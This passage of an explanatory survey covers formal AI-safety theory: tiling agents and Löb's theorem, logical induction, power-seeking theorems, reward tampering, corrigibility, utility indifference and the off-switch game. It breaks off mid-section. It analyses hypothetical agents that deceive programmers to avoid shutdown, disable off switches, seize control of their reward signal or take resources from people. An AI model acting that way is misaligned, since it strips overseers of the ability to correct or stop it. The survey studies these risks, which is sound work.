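An engineer could avoid this problem by giving the successor the simple rule "step if *p* is 7 or less" and verifying that rule. This works because the parent can work out in advance what the successor will do. In their 2013 paper on tiling agents, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff were interested in successors cleverer than their makers. A maker can't forecast everything such a successor will do, just as a person who plays worse than a chess program can't forecast its every move. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore adopted what they called the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction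 writer Vernor Vinge, which holds that trust in a successor has to come from abstract reasoning about how it decides rather than from a forecast of its actions.

Real machines can search only for proofs up to some length *k*, which is of limited help. For any particular *k* and φ, T can prove "if φ has a proof of at most *k* symbols, then φ", if necessary by checking every string of up to *k* symbols. But such a proof is far longer than *k* symbols, so a parent that relied on it would need a much higher length limit than its successor. Andrew Critch proved a bounded version of Löb's theorem in 2019. By his theorem, if T proves the implication above for all large *k* at once, then φ has a proof within the limit for every sufficiently large *k*.

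*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) derives the bounded theorem from weaker assumptions and applies it to cooperation between programs. It considers a program that reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it finds a short enough proof that the opponent will cooperate. When the program meets its own copy, the design guarantees that if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate. It follows by Löb's theorem that there is such a proof, so both cooperate.

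### Chains of trust

The first repair is to have each agent trust only a weaker system than its own. Given a system T₀, T₁ is T₀ plus the axiom "if T₀ proves φ, then φ" for every φ, T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. Löb's theorem does not forbid this, because the axioms added to each system apply only to proofs in the system below it. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a child that uses T₂, which can approve a grandchild that uses T₁, which can approve a great-grandchild that uses T₀, but the great-grandchild cannot approve any successor.

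A parent that starts at level one billion can have a billion successive rewrites, but each generation can prove less than the one before. Starting with a system above all the finite levels doesn't help, because the first successor would have to use some particular finite level, and each later successor would have to use a lower one.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for agents that could approve successors like themselves indefinitely. They called them tiling agents because the design repeats like tiles on a floor. One of their constructions adds a symbol κ to the language, which stands for an unspecified natural number. It also adds a limited form of self-trust: if κ is greater than 0 and T proves a claim about κ, then the same claim holds for κ − 1. The agents take an action only if they can prove "no harm occurs in the next κ steps".

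Suppose the parent can prove that its own first step is harmless. Its successor will act only on a proof that the next κ steps are harmless, and the limited self-trust lets the parent conclude that the first κ − 1 of those are. Adding the parent's own step gives the κ harmless steps that the parent had to prove. The successor can use the same system to approve its own successor, so the chain can continue indefinitely.

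The new axioms are safe to add because they are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they have no effect. If κ is 1, they only guarantee claims about 0, which are true by the previous case, and the same argument applies to each larger number. An outside observer can therefore conclude that no harm occurs in any number of steps, as long as the other axioms hold. The method depends on phrasing the goal as a countdown, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regarded it as only a partial answer. They did not settle how an agent that reasons with probabilities should judge changes to itself.

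An agent can also trust itself too much. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, also at MIRI, described the procrastination paradox, in which an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. The agent reasons that tomorrow's version of itself will act only on a proof that the button eventually gets pressed. Since it trusts that proof, it concludes that it can leave the button alone today. It reasons the same way every day, so the button never gets pressed.

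Fallenstein and Soares wrote about the wider problem of reasoning about more intelligent successors, which they called Vingean reflection. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), they also showed that certain proof-based agents can tile when they can prove some basic properties of their environment. Soares then gave a simpler version of the proof for environments that take the form of a causal graph, a diagram of which events influence which others.

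### Probabilities instead of proofs

Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried a different approach in 2013, in a paper on the definability of truth in probabilistic logic. Alfred Tarski had shown that a consistent system of this kind cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express "this sentence is false". Christiano and his co-authors replaced truth with probability. Their reasoner gives each sentence φ a probability ℙ(φ), and its language has a symbol P for those same probabilities. The reflection principle is:

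If *a* < ℙ(φ) < *b*, then ℙ(*a* < P(φ) < *b*) = 1.

A reasoner that follows the principle must give the sentence "my probability for this sentence is less than one half" a probability of exactly one half. If it gave a lower probability, the principle would make it certain of that fact, and so certain that the sentence is true. If it gave a higher one, it would be certain that the sentence is false. A probability of one half leads to no contradiction, because the principle lets the reasoner know its own probabilities to any precision short of exact. The reasoner is sure that the value lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but undecided about whether it is just below one half.

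MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) described the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. But the result shows only that suitable probabilities exist and doesn't give a practical way to compute them.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, gives an algorithm for assigning probabilities to logical sentences. It uses a market in which a share in each sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's probability for φ on day *n* is the price at which it will buy or sell shares in φ that day. The market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trading strategy that risks only a finite amount of money can make unlimited profits from it (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, 2017).

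Suppose a program prints 0 on every input but takes years to run on any large one. If the market kept pricing "the program prints 0 on input *n*" at 50 cents, a trader could buy a share for every *n* and make unlimited profit. A logical inductor's prices for these sentences must therefore approach one dollar, and they do so long before anyone has run the program on those inputs.

The criterion also yields a kind of self-trust. The inductor's present price for φ, conditional on its price for φ being above 90 cents on some later day, is at least about 90 cents, with an error that shrinks to zero as the days pass. This is a probabilistic relative of □φ → φ, but it does not make the inductor believe everything or conflict with Gödel's theorem. An inductor that starts from ordinary arithmetic becomes nearly certain that arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction shorter than a million symbols,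 or than any other computable bound, but its price for "arithmetic is consistent" never settles at one dollar.

These results hold in the long run, which may be very long. The price of every provable sentence tends to one dollar, and that of every refutable sentence to zero. A formula for how many days each price takes to come within 10 cents of its limit would therefore give an algorithm that separates provable sentences from refutable ones. No such algorithm exists, for reasons closely related to the halting problem. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) point out in *Understanding Trust* that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything.

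The algorithm also needs far too much computation to be practical. Each day it simulates a longer list of traders and searches by brute force for prices at which their combined trades can earn at most a tiny amount, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The criterion rules out unlimited losses but allows any finite number of mistakes, and a single mistake may be enough to make a self-modifying AI unsafe.

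### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a self-rewriting AI, the Gödel machine, ten years before the work on tiling agents. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial software, the known properties of the environment, and a utility function that scores outcomes. One part of the program acts in the world while another searches for proofs. If the search finds a proof that making a particular rewrite now has higher expected utility than continuing to search, the machine makes the rewrite. The rewrite can change any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

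The tiling agents above must prove that no successor ever does harm, whereas the Gödel machine only has to prove, from its axioms, that a change increases its expected utility. This condition is easier to meet, but meeting it doesn't show that the utility function matches what people want.

In a passage quoted in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026), Schmidhuber acknowledged a limit that goes back to Gödel, which is that even with unlimited computing power the machine must ignore any improvement whose value it cannot prove. This may not matter much for many rewrites, such as a faster sorting routine, whose benefits a proof can establish directly. But if a new proof searcher is valuable mainly because of the further rewrites it will discover, the machine has to show that the new searcher's theorems will be true, and it faces the Löbian obstacle again.

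### Tiling for agents that maximise expected utility

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. His observation removed an obstacle but did not show that any probabilistic agent would tile. Demski and colleagues give some first theorems, which they describe as mathematical sketches. They say an agent trusts its later self if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify that self.

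These agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would be in. Dai's second version, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy at the start. If utility depends only on behaviour, a UDT 1.1 agent has nothing to gain from modifying itself, and the proof is short. Any policy that includes self-modifications can be matched by one that replaces each of them with an action that looks identical from outside, such as a robot pretending to use a soldering iron on itself. The agent then voluntarily does whatever the modification would have forced it to do. Both policies produce the same behaviour, so they have the same utility.

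Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that has chosen all its future actions in advance has no later decisions to trust. Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, chooses one action at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for one of each. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red again, and it would have done better to modify itself beforehand to always press green.

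The main theorem rules out such traps by assumption and then shows that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. The agent knows how it will make its later decisions but not what they will be, as the Vingean principle requires. The other assumptions are demanding:

- Each self-modification may change the agent's response to only one observation, and may not force further self-modifications.
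- The agent must be able to estimate the value of its future choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

The theorem also falls short of the safety property one would want. An agent that does not strictly prefer to modify itself may still be indifferent, and an indifferent agent could remove a safeguard without contradicting the theorem. The expected utilities also come from the agent's own beliefs, which may be wrong.

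Demski and colleagues hope to replace the unrealistic assumptions with something like logical induction, which does not yet support a suitable version of UDT. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a 2024 call for researchers to join this work, Demski mentioned a limited tiling result for a decision theory that uses logical induction. A more recent draft, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to go further. Its agent learns from experience, and the average advantage it sees in modifying itself shrinks to zero over many rounds. Even if the proofs are right, the agent could still see a large advantage in occasional rounds, and one irreversible modification in such a round would end this trend.

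### Does the obstacle matter if real systems don't act on proofs?

Today's leading AI systems act without first looking for a proof, and developers train their successors without requiring one. People also trust their own future reasoning without having proved it consistent. It is therefore hard to argue that the Löbian obstacle itself will cause an accident. A proof-based AI that ran into it would refuse to build a successor, which is a fairly safe failure.

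MIRI cared about the Löbian obstacle because of Yudkowsky's argument about an AI that rewrites itself a billion times. On this view, the obstacle is a sign of how poorly anyone understands justified self-trust, since even an idealised agent with unlimited computing power cannot explain why it should trust its own copy. This leaves open whether the obstacle matters in practice.

The consistency of T is probably the safest assumption in the trusted base. Mathematicians have worked with the standard axioms of arithmetic for more than a century without finding a contradiction, whereas bugs in proof checkers are well documented.

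Builders can also avoid the obstacle by requiring every change to pass the same checker, which no change can alter. The AI then never has to approve a new way of approving changes. However, the checker and its specification never improve, so any mistake in them is permanent.

Some work from 2026 adopts such restrictions. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) shows that no universal procedure can certify whether a proposed modification improves an agent, a result close to Rice's theorem. It also shows that certification becomes possible only with limits such as bounded evaluation and a finite set of proposals. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) replaces exact self-verification with the weaker requirement that an AI's trust in its successor be approximately right over a limited period.

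*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) replaces proofs with statistical tests. The base model stays frozen, and the agent can modify only the software around it and a small add-on that steers it. Each change has to pass a test that draws on a fixed error budget. This partly addresses Yudkowsky's objection that small risks add up. If the first change may use half of a 1 percent budget, the second a quarter, and so on, the total chance of a wrong acceptance never exceeds 1 percent, however many changes follow. But the budget covers only errors in what the test measures. A change that does well on every measured task but causes a disaster in an untested situation would pass without using any of the budget.

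## Theorems that predict power-seeking and reward tampering

Some researchers have tried to prove that advanced AI would be dangerous, rather than that a particular system is safe. They start from an informal argument that Omohundro made in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed in 2012. Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence is that some intermediate goals help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, an agent trying to cure a disease and one trying to make paperclips would both do better with more money, more computing power and no interruptions. If power over people is one of these intermediate goals, a capable AI could be dangerous with almost any badly chosen final goal.

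### Power as average success

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, gave the leading formal version of this argument. They define power in a Markov decision process as the ability to achieve a range of goals, where each goal is a reward function R that gives every state a number. Let V*_R(*s*, γ) be the most reward an agent can expect to collect from state *s* onwards. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward *t* steps ahead counts for only γ^*t* of its value. If D is a probability distribution over reward functions, then:

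POWER_D(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average over D of [V*_R(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step because the total would usually grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or enter a room with three doors. Each door leads to a different end state, A, B or C, where the agent stays for good. The reward of every state is an independent random draw, uniform between 0 and 1. In shutdown the agent gets a single draw, which averages 1/2, so the power of that state is 1/2. In the room it can pick the best of three draws, which averages 3/4.

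Suppose the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, so only the reward in its end state matters. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and one of them is shutdown, so avoiding shutdown is optimal with probability 3/4. This probability is the same for any continuous distribution, not just the uniform one, as long as the rewards are independent and identically distributed.

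The optimal move can also be the one that leads to less power. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The first move is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions, because the higher-power state is a detour for most goals.

### What "most reward functions" means

There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues sort them into groups called orbits, each containing every way to assign one list of rewards to the states. For example, there are 24 ways to assign the rewards 10, 3, 2 and 1 to the four end states. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of them, and another state gets it in the remaining 18. A claim holds for most reward functions if, in every orbit, it is true for at least as many assignments as its opposite.

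The proof for the fork works by swapping rewards:

- Take any arrangement that makes shutdown the single best end state.
- Swap the rewards of shutdown and A. Now A is the best end state, so it is optimal to avoid shutdown.
- Reversing the swap recovers the original arrangement, so two different arrangements never produce the same result.
- At least as many arrangements therefore favour avoiding shutdown as favour choosing it.

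The swap also works with B and C, so every arrangement that favours shutdown is matched by three that favour avoiding it. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised the guarantee for a similar small environment from at least half of every orbit to at least three quarters. The paper suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes immediate death optimal for the player in Pac-Man.

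The general theorem replaces "more end states" with a looser comparison, in which the agent's options after one action contain a relabelled copy of its options after another. For agents that discount future rewards, the copy must match step by step, and few environments are that symmetrical. For agents that care only about the long-run average reward, the comparison is limited to the states or cycles in which they can remain. This version of the theorem applies to Pac-Man, where the "game over" screen is a single end state and a living player can still reach thousands of others. The rules of the game are fixed, but the theorem covers every assignment of rewards to states, and most of these are very different from the game's real score.

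### What counts as a state

Now suppose that the machine at the fork has an indicator light that stays on after shutdown, and that the agent can choose among five colours for it. There are now eight end states, five of them shutdowns, so avoiding shutdown is optimal with probability only 3/8. The theorem is still true, but it now implies that shutdown is more likely to be optimal, although nothing important about the machine has changed.

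Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects with a larger version of this case. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a big network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, most reward functions favour going there. He argues that either this prediction is right, and engineers have an easy way to make an AI harmless, or a sophisticated agent would regard all those states as much the same. In the second case, the number of states is a poor guide to the agent's behaviour, and the prediction about shutdown loses its support too.

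The right count of states depends on which differences matter to the agent, but the theorem was supposed to work without that knowledge. An agent normally can't choose what happens after shutdown, so if the colour of the light is random, the five states there amount to one option, a lottery. With uniform rewards, the chance that avoiding shutdown is optimal then rises to 85 percent. But if the agent doesn't care about the differences between A, B and C behind the three doors, they amount to one state, and the odds are even. The proof is valid, but its definition fails because "state" doesn't match the intended concept of a distinct option.

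### Resources, and agents that are not optimal

Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had modelled resources directly in 2016. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes their model as a world of separate regions. The agent distributes resources among the regions, and fixed rules determine how each region changes and how many new resources the agent gets.

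Suppose an agent in such a world cares only about region 1, where extra resources are always useful, and can take more resources from region 2 than it uses up in taking them. Any plan that leaves region 2 alone is then worse for the agent than one that takes region 2's resources and uses them in region 1. If people live in region 2, the agent harms them without any hostility. However, the premises already contain much of this conclusion, because the agent must be indifferent to region 2 and the people there must be unable to make taking their resources a net loss. Tarsney objects that results with such specific assumptions give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations.

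Turner and Tadepalli dropped a different assumption, that agents are optimal. Their theorem requires only that a decision procedure be retargetable, which roughly means that if some setting of its parameters makes it favour a small set of outcomes, rearranging those parameters makes it favour a larger set. In a training process, the parameters might be the reward function. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents this work as the step from optimal policies to learned, real-world ones.

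Suppose an agent at the fork picks the end state with the highest reward only 40 percent of the time, and each of the others 20 percent of the time. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and A also swaps their chances of being picked, so the earlier proof still works. Averaged over all 24 arrangements of the rewards, this agent avoids shutdown three quarters of the time. A procedure that always picks shutdown, whatever the rewards, is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

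An agent that picks an end state at random also avoids shutdown three quarters of the time, so a statistical tendency to avoid shutdown needn't involve any motive to survive. This matters because people worry that a power-seeking agent will work around obstacles, and an agent that avoids shutdown only by chance won't resist when somebody comes to switch it off.

### Agents with random goals

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), imagines a superintelligent agent with random desires. How much it wants each possible world is an independent random number, distributed symmetrically around an average that is the same for every world. In a single choice between two acts, this agent is equally likely to prefer either, so it has no bias towards survival or seizing resources. The result is less damaging to Bostrom's thesis than it looks, because it covers only a single choice, and resources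 are useful mainly for what an agent can do later.

Gallow does find some biases in sequences of choices. An agent that can take one prize today or wait for a choice among many others will probably wait. It also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose that with its present desires it will later choose freely between *a* and *b*, but that with altered desires it would certainly choose *a*. Keeping its desires gives it the better of two outcomes instead of only one. If all the outcomes have identically distributed values, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality does not require this, because an agent that drops a goal is not failing to pursue any goal it still has.

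Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, but none of the three biases is a bias towards survival or power. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death and the same choice again if it survives. If the agent has random desires and commits to a complete plan at the start, it is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, because playing leads to more choices later. An act can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither. Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of building a superintelligence.

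Tarsney defends more of the original thesis. His agents maximise expected utility in a finite decision tree. He assumes only that the distribution over their goals treats all outcomes alike, rules out no kind of goal, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything. An agent's power is the range of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about. Tarsney proves three results about an agent that must choose between two positions:

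- If one position offers every lottery that the other does, and at least one more, the agent is more likely to choose it.
- If one position expands the agent's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. For example, a position from which it can give any outcome an 80 percent chance is better, whatever it wants, than one from which it can manage only 40 percent.
- If one position offers more only after somebody relabels the outcomes, the agent is at least as likely to choose it, but not always more likely.

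Survival roughly fits the first case, because a living agent can always do nothing and get the outcome that would have followed its death. Tarsney also shows that such agents may accept some risk in exchange for more power.

Most real choices give up some options to gain others, and it may be impossible to rank the alternatives by power. Suppose one act guarantees outcome A and another gives A, B and C a one-third chance each. An agent that likes A best takes the guarantee, and one that likes A least takes the lottery. An agent that ranks A second chooses based on whether A is closer in value to the best outcome or the worst. The chance that a random agent takes the guarantee could therefore be anywhere from one third to two thirds, depending on which goals are common. Tarsney proves that no convergent goal can rank every pair of options.

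The theorems are most informative when an agent has a real chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which is also the case that worries people most. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome, so it has every option that any other position offers.

Thorstad points out that power in this sense is only an ability, which an agent could use to benefit humanity. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that agents will pursue power even if that means permanently disempowering people. Most people have a use for money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. An agent with a random goal probably wouldn't share those concerns, so the comparison applies to AI systems only if training gives them goals that are far from random.

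### Agents that intervene in their own reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) predicts a more specific danger, using an argument from assumptions rather than a theorem. Suppose a factory robot receives a reward whenever an inspector approves its work and presses a button. The robot considers two hypotheses about what earns the reward, good work and the signal from the button. Both fit everything it has seen, because the inspector has pressed the button only after good work. The robot can test them by doing bad work and pressing the button itself. If the reward arrives, the first hypothesis is false, but no observation can refute the second, because every reward comes with the signal.

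The robot then does best by taking control of the signal and keeping it. It can always make that control a little more secure by getting more energy and reducing the number of potential intruders. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen and colleagues conclude that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for resources such as energy. Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Decoder that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with human survival.

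Every step of the argument needs an assumption that one can challenge:

- The agent takes the button hypothesis seriously. A learner with a strong enough bias towards the intended goal would ignore it. Thorstad thinks that language models understand people well enough to avoid many crude misreadings of their goals. He asked GPT-4o whether, if its only aim were to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give every living person tumours for research, and it refused. But a model's answer in conversation is weak evidence of how an agent would act if tampering paid.
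- The agent finds it worthwhile to test the two hypotheses. An agent that plans only for the near future or avoids risk might never run the experiment.
- Some available action gives the agent control over its reward. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary of the paper, concedes that this fails for systems with few possible actions, but notes that internet access could open up many more.
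- The agent can defeat the people who try to stop it. This assumes that winning is possible, which good security might prevent, and that the defenders don't have equally capable AI.
- The agent plans to get as much reward as it can. Turner has argued that trained agents need not do so.

Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to avoid the problem and their concerns about each. Besides short planning horizons and risk aversion, these include training an agent to imitate people, having it choose at random among fairly good actions instead of taking the best one, and having it infer its goal from human behaviour.

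*Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies which agents have a reason to tamper. One of its remedies, called current-RF optimization in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter), is to have the agent judge every plan by its current reward function. Suppose a robot that earns points for assembling parts could rewrite its reward function to award a thousand points for doing nothing. An ordinary reward maximiser would make the change. An agent with the remedy would give that plan a score of zero, because it produces no assembled parts. The remedy protects the reward function but not its inputs, so the robot might still gain by fooling the sensor that counts the parts.

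### From reward functions to trained networks

Turner objects that in common training methods, reward is a number that determines how strongly to reinforce whatever the network has just done, and the network may never observe this number. If the factory robot never pressed the button during training, no update reinforced button-pressing. The trained network may be disposed to do good work, or work that looks good to inspectors, without having reward as a goal.

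This shows that trained agents need not pursue reward, but some still might. A robot that happened to press the button during training would receive strong reinforcement for pressing it again. The objection is also weak against a system designed to predict reward and search for plans that maximise it, which is close to the agent Cohen and colleagues describe.

Turner has since expressed reservations about his first theorem, and they also explain why it makes a poor forecast. The theorem counts the reward functions for which an optimal policy avoids shutdown. Treating that count as a probability for trained networks requires assuming that training produces optimal policies and that every arrangement of rewards is equally likely. Turner and colleagues had warned that learned policies are rarely optimal and that designers usually try to specify a good reward, and they said their results do not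 prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. The retargetability argument does not require optimal policies, and retargetability is plausible for many training methods because developers need to be able to steer a system towards different goals. But the argument still treats all arrangements as equally likely.

Thorstad argues by example that the number of value arrangements favouring an action is a poor guide to how likely the action is. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options greatly increases the number of arrangements that favour crime, yet hardly affects the chance that he commits a crime.

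Counting arrangements makes more sense for situations outside training, where the training rewards may fit many different goals. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued in 2023 that trained agents will probably have incentives to seek power, and that these incentives help to predict what the agents will do in new situations. However, the goals a network learns are not a random draw from those that fit its training, and how networks generalise is an empirical question. Tarsney's theorems are more general than the earlier ones, but they describe agents with random goals, and Thorstad's question to GPT-4o is only an anecdote. Gallow likewise thinks that the dangers are hard to identify "from the armchair", and that researchers will have to investigate what desires, if any, future AI systems are likely to have.

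## Theorems about agents that accept shutdown

Even if most goals give an AI a reason to avoid shutdown, designers might be able to find one that does not. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out what such a goal would have to achieve. It defines an agent as corrigible if it cooperates when its programmers try to correct it or turn it off. Such an agent does not deceive the programmers, repairs or at least reports broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' control when it modifies itself or builds other systems.

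To study the problem in miniature, Soares and colleagues consider an agent with a shutdown button. They look for a utility function that meets five requirements:

- The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
- It has no incentive to prevent people from pressing the button.
- It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
- It builds successors and subsystems only if they also obey shutdown commands.
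- Otherwise it pursues its normal goal, a utility function called U_N.

### Utility indifference

A simple design uses U_N as long as nobody presses the button, and gives the agent a fixed payoff *c* for shutting down if somebody does, but *c* is hard to choose. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from its normal work and a 50 percent chance that someone will press the button. By giving up one point of work to deceive the programmers, it can cut that chance to 10 percent. Honesty is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c*, and deception is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c*, so the agent deceives them if *c* is below 7.75. If it can instead give up one point to raise the chance to 90 percent, it does so when *c* is above 10.25. The safe range shrinks towards 10 as the agent has to give up less to manipulate the programmers. The agent's prospects also change as it works, so a payoff that was safe at first may become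 too low if the work goes better than expected.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had imagined an AI whose overseer sits in a room with a finger on a detonator. This arrangement doesn't make the AI safe, because it could take control of the explosives, the detonator or the overseer. Armstrong's idea was to compensate the AI so exactly for the loss that it has no reason to interfere. Soares and colleagues studied this version of the idea:

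- If nobody presses the button, U = U_N.
- If somebody does, U = U_S + f(*a*), where f(*a*) = E[U_N | no press, *a*] − E[U_S | press, *a*].

Here U_S is a utility function that rewards shutting down, *a* is the agent's action before anyone decides about the button, and E is an expected value. The first part of f adds the value of the work the agent would have done, and the second part subtracts what it expects to get from shutting down. The agent therefore expects the same value whether or not anyone presses the button. In the example, honesty is now worth 10 points and deception nine. After a press, no later action can change f, so the agent maximises U_S and shuts down.

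Soares and colleagues prove that, before anyone presses the shutdown button, this agent acts exactly like one that maximises U_N and believes nobody will press it. That removes the incentive to spend resources on deception but leads to two failures.

The first concerns successors. Suppose the agent is writing control software for construction machines. Including a stop command reduces its score for work by one point, and U_S deducts 1,000 points if the machines keep running after someone presses the button. If the agent leaves out the command and the button is pressed, U_S falls by 1,000, but f rises by 1,000 to compensate. Leaving out the command is therefore worth 10 points whether or not anyone presses the button, and including it is worth 9. The general theorem is that the agent will not give up any U_N to prevent a loss of U_S, however large. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure,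 but the agent still acts as if it had false beliefs, and may therefore take bad gambles.

The second failure involves a coin that is worth 10 points to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the toss is worth 5 points on average. The agent can also build an arm that presses the button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10, and the agent builds the arm. If it could not reach its own button, it might commit to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press the button for it. It would also dismantle any device that presses the button after heads. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve this problem, but they leave the details to future work.

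The formula also assumes a definition of U_S. For a program on one computer, shutting down can mean saving its state and turning off the power. Shutdown is harder to define for an agent that is constructing a building. If all its cranes stop at once, people nearby may be in danger, and if it has to dismantle its work first, part of it must keep running for days.

A later paper, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), constructs agents that provably satisfy all five requirements and a sixth, but it also describes a case in which such an agent is less corrigible than one would like. The list of requirements is therefore an imperfect definition of corrigibility.

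### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the agent uncertain about its goal instead of compensating it for shutdown. A robot tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. It can take an action immediately, which bypasses the off switch, or switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

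Suppose the robot's proposed action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 if she always decides correctly, because she stops the action whenever it would be harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that waiting for a perfectly rational human is never worse than acting immediately or switching off, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either beneficial or harmful.

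If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e* = 6 − 10*e*. The robot therefore stops deferring to her once *e* exceeds 0.4, which is also the probability that the robot's own judgement is wrong. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the robot defers only to people who are less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 99 percent sure the action is good would not defer to anyone who is wrong more than 1 percent of the time.

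In the paper's own model of human error, mistakes are rarer when more is at stake, but the trade-off is similar. Its example is a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. At the other extreme, according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too uncertain about what people want has a strong incentive to ask, but is too inefficient to be useful.

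*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the model to cases where the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. If the AI observes everything the human observes, it has no incentive to defer to her, which is worrying when an AI has access to all of its overseer's files and messages. Counterintuitively, giving the human more information or the AI less can make the AI defer less.

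Another problem, raised by Ryan Carey in 2018, is that the robot's prior may be misspecified. Suppose the action is harmful, but a programming error makes the robot start out 99 percent sure that it is good. The robot also believes, correctly, that the human errs 10 percent of the time. If she reaches for the switch, the robot uses Bayes' rule and still calculates that the action is good with probability 0.099/(0.099 + 0.009), or about 92 percent. It concludes that she has probably made a mistake, and by its own estimate it would have done better to disable the switch beforehand.

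Making an agent more uncertain doesn't make it accept correction if the uncertainty is about the wrong question. Soares and colleagues describe an agent whose goal is to maximise people's internal satisfaction, and whose programmers expect to correct it by expressing their dissatisfaction. The agent might be very uncertain whether opiates or stimulants make people more satisfied, and want to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

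In the off-switch game, pressing the switch gives the robot evidence about the value of an action, and the robot complies because that evidence is useful. People want an off switch mainly for cases where the robot's reasoning has gone wrong, including its reasoning about how much weight to give the person at the switch.

### Agents that ignore interruptions while learning

A robot that learns by trial and error might come to avoid its operator's interruptions without reasoning about buttons. In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Armstrong addressed this by calling an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't prevent it from eventually learning the policy that would be best without them.

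Suppose a robot chooses each morning whether to work indoors, which earns 0.6 points, or go out to the yard. In the yard it earns one point if it loads a truck and nothing if it returns indoors. On half of all days the operator makes it return. The robot keeps an estimate, Q(*s*, *a*), of the total reward it will get if it takes action *a* in state *s*. After each action it moves the estimate towards the reward it received plus γ times the estimated value of what comes next. Two standard learning methods calculate that last value differently:

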